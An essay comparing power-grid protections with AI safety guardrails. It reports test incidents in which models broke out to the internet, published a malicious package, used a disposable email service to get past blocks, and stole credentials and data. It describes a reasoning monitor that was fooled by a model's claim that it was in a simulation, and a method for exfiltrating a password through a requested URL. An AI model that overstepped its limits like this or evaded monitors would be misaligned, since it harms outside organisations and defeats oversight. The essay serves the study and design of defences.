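Deleting a database harms its owners, who can keep a backup. Once an agent sends data to a stranger or publishes software, the owner no longer controls every copy. A repository's operators can remove a harmful program from their website, but not from the computers where people have already installed it.

A fixed rule can check where an agent sends data, how much it sends and how much money it spends, but these measures are only loosely related to harm. On a power line, by contrast, a larger overload heats the metal more. A limit on data volume would stop an agent from copying an entire archive, but it would let through a stolen password of a few bytes. It could also let through 1,200 personal records of 500 bytes each, which total 0.6 megabytes, less than many photographs.

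Recent incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much can depend on one boundary. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine to retrieve a secret from. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected.

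| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

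Fifteen systems installed the package from Mythos 5. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Deleting the package from PyPI afterwards would not have undone that break-in.

### A mis-set boundary and a mis-set relay

The open internet connection resembles the relay near Niagara in 1965. In both cases a protection was set wrongly, the people who relied on it did not know, and nothing went wrong until conditions exposed the error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases after a search of about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or greater severity.

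A routine test could have revealed the misconfiguration. Before each exercise, a program inside the test environment could have tried to contact an outside computer, and the exercise would have started only if the attempt failed. This is the same kind of test as sending a veto layer a dispatch it must refuse. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

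The comparison with power grids breaks down when an AI system does not operate within a closed boundary. Electric current follows every available path in proportions that engineers can calculate, and it does not search for new paths when a breaker opens. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and the address required a phone number. The model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service. PyPI's blocklist was also a fixed rule, and it failed because it did not include that service.

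An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get past a system's protections than a single fault is. If each route out of the system has a 99 per cent chance of being properly closed, a fault that reaches one route gets through 1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries 100 independent routes has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one open. The models in these incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, long enough for many attempts.

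An owner can reduce this danger by blocking every destination except a short list of permitted ones, so that nobody has to foresee each forbidden route. The list still depends on the software that enforces it. Anthropic's July disclosure mentions that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, and those models did not need anyone to leave the connection open by mistake. Some tasks also require internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

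Anthropic at first saw its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that stopped on its own may have done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

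Better training made severely harmful actions less frequent, but not by enough to replace the boundary. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

It also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A second set, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. A relay can't make this mistake because it has no input for the dispatcher's reasons. The same monitors caught the other incidents,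 and written reasoning is still useful to investigators, but a veto layer needs evidence that the controller did not write.

### A chatbot asked for dangerous information

Any harm from a chatbot's answer comes from what a reader does with it, perhaps months later and in another country. A fixed rule can search the answer for banned words or passages from known dangerous documents, but it will miss paraphrases, translations, and sets of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

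*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot giving harmful advice to show how hard it can be to write a safety rule. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a precise rule would need a very detailed model of it. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. An easier substitute, such as a score for suspicious wording, may match human judgement in ordinary conversations but fail when someone searches for answers that score well.

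People deliberately search for gaps in an AI system's safeguards, whereas lightning strikes the grid regardless of which failures are on the contingency list. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

The chatbot meets the condition of having a safe fallback better than the grid does, because it can always refuse to answer. Refusing leaves the world as it was, and someone with a legitimate question can usually look elsewhere. But a filter can refuse a large number of harmless questions. Suppose people ask 10 million questions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the others will stop 95 dangerous answers and about 100,000 harmless ones. It will also let through five dangerous answers that nobody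 can take back.

For some dangers, it is better to place the check later in the steps that lead from words to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine receives an exact sequence, so a program can compare it with a list of dangerous sequences and block the order before any DNA is made. Like a relay, it applies the same check no matter who wrote the order or what explanation came with it. It can't protect against dangers missing from the list, or against harms that need no synthesiser.

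### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not

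An N-1 check has close equivalents of all three. The network equations serve as the world model, the line limits and contingency list as the specification, and the calculation for each loss as the verifier. As with a shield, the guarantee holds only as far as the model is right. The proposal also includes a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a trusted backup system for cases where switching the AI off would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion.

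They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure and the world may change after the test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their treatment of model errors shows why it may help to approve an AI only for a limited time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

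(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a decision every five minutes, the chance of no errors is 97 per cent over one day but only 42 per cent over 30 days. An owner who can check the model against reality and renew the approval every day therefore gets a much stronger guarantee for each approval period than one who does so every 30 days.

The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for open-ended tasks. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that safety proofs would require knowledge of biology far beyond present science, and that verified software is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

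They offer three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. If an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The point about explicit assumptions is sound, since they are a large part of what makes N-1 auditable. The argument from dangerous planners is weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work and an attacker needs only one. Allowing for uncertainty can also rule out every option, as on the three-bus grid, where too wide a safety margin left no acceptable dispatch. A model of human society would need far wider margins, and a verifier that applied them might reject almost everything.

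### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took these ideas to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a verified check between a powerful AI and the world, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks.

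One of the projects it funded concerns the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes work on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which are too numerous for central dispatch. The researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers train together. They planned a series of test problems, software for training and comparing controllers, and an extension that would work with the gatekeeper. The University of Oxford (2025) said when announcing the award that the project aimed to give grid operators enough confidence to adopt the method.

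The results listed so far are a way to coordinate large numbers of devices within network limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady grid frequency by capping their processors' power use. Neither tests the gatekeeper. The data-centre result is still interesting because it would turn loads that have disturbed the grid by disconnecting into loads that support it.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than expected and that commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for that work. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, while letting existing projects finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had assumed that high-risk AI might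 not become openly available, and it judged that this assumption was wrong.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann has shifted the programme towards tools that help AI agents write software together with proofs that the software is correct. The thesis still lists energy dispatch as a possible application. It also describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which is essentially the Simplex design. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

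ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now puts cybersecurity first. On the programme's updated page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power grids and water systems. Many of these connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

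ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the lack of agreement, not because a test failed, so a gatekeeper may still be technically possible. But the best-funded attempt to build something like the grid's veto layer for powerful AI will probably end without testing one on a grid. A verified firewall would still be useful, because a list of permitted destinations is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

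### Rules that need no model of the world

Many useful rules avoid the objection about world models because they do not require a definition of harm. Examples include a permission that keeps an agent out of the customers' database, a spending limit of $50 a day, and a 48-hour delay on deletions. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about simple devices, such as a machine that provably refuses anyone without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time.

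These rules limit how much an agent can do or give people time to undo it, but they have weaknesses. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from using free services, as the disposable email address in the Mythos 5 incident shows. A permission doesn't prevent misuse of whatever it allows. A delay can cause harm when someone urgently needs to delete a leaked password, so the owner needs an emergency route that the agent can't use.

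Narrow rules also do not address some of the dangers that motivated guaranteed safe AI. They protect an organisation that applies them, but have no effect on a capable model that somebody else runs without them. They also offer little help with the chatbot, because the danger is in its text, and producing text is all it is permitted to do.

For an agent inside one organisation, however, the owner can sort actions by whether they are reversible, which is much easier than judging whether each is harmful. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take almost seven hours, and the reviewer would soon stop reading carefully. If only ten of the actions delete, pay, publish or send something outside the organisation, reviewing those takes 20 minutes.

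The sorting has to depend on what an action can do, not on what its name suggests. For example, an agent that seems only to be reading a web page can send a password to the website's owner by putting it in the address it requests. A rule that delays outgoing messages but allows unrestricted browsing would not prevent this.
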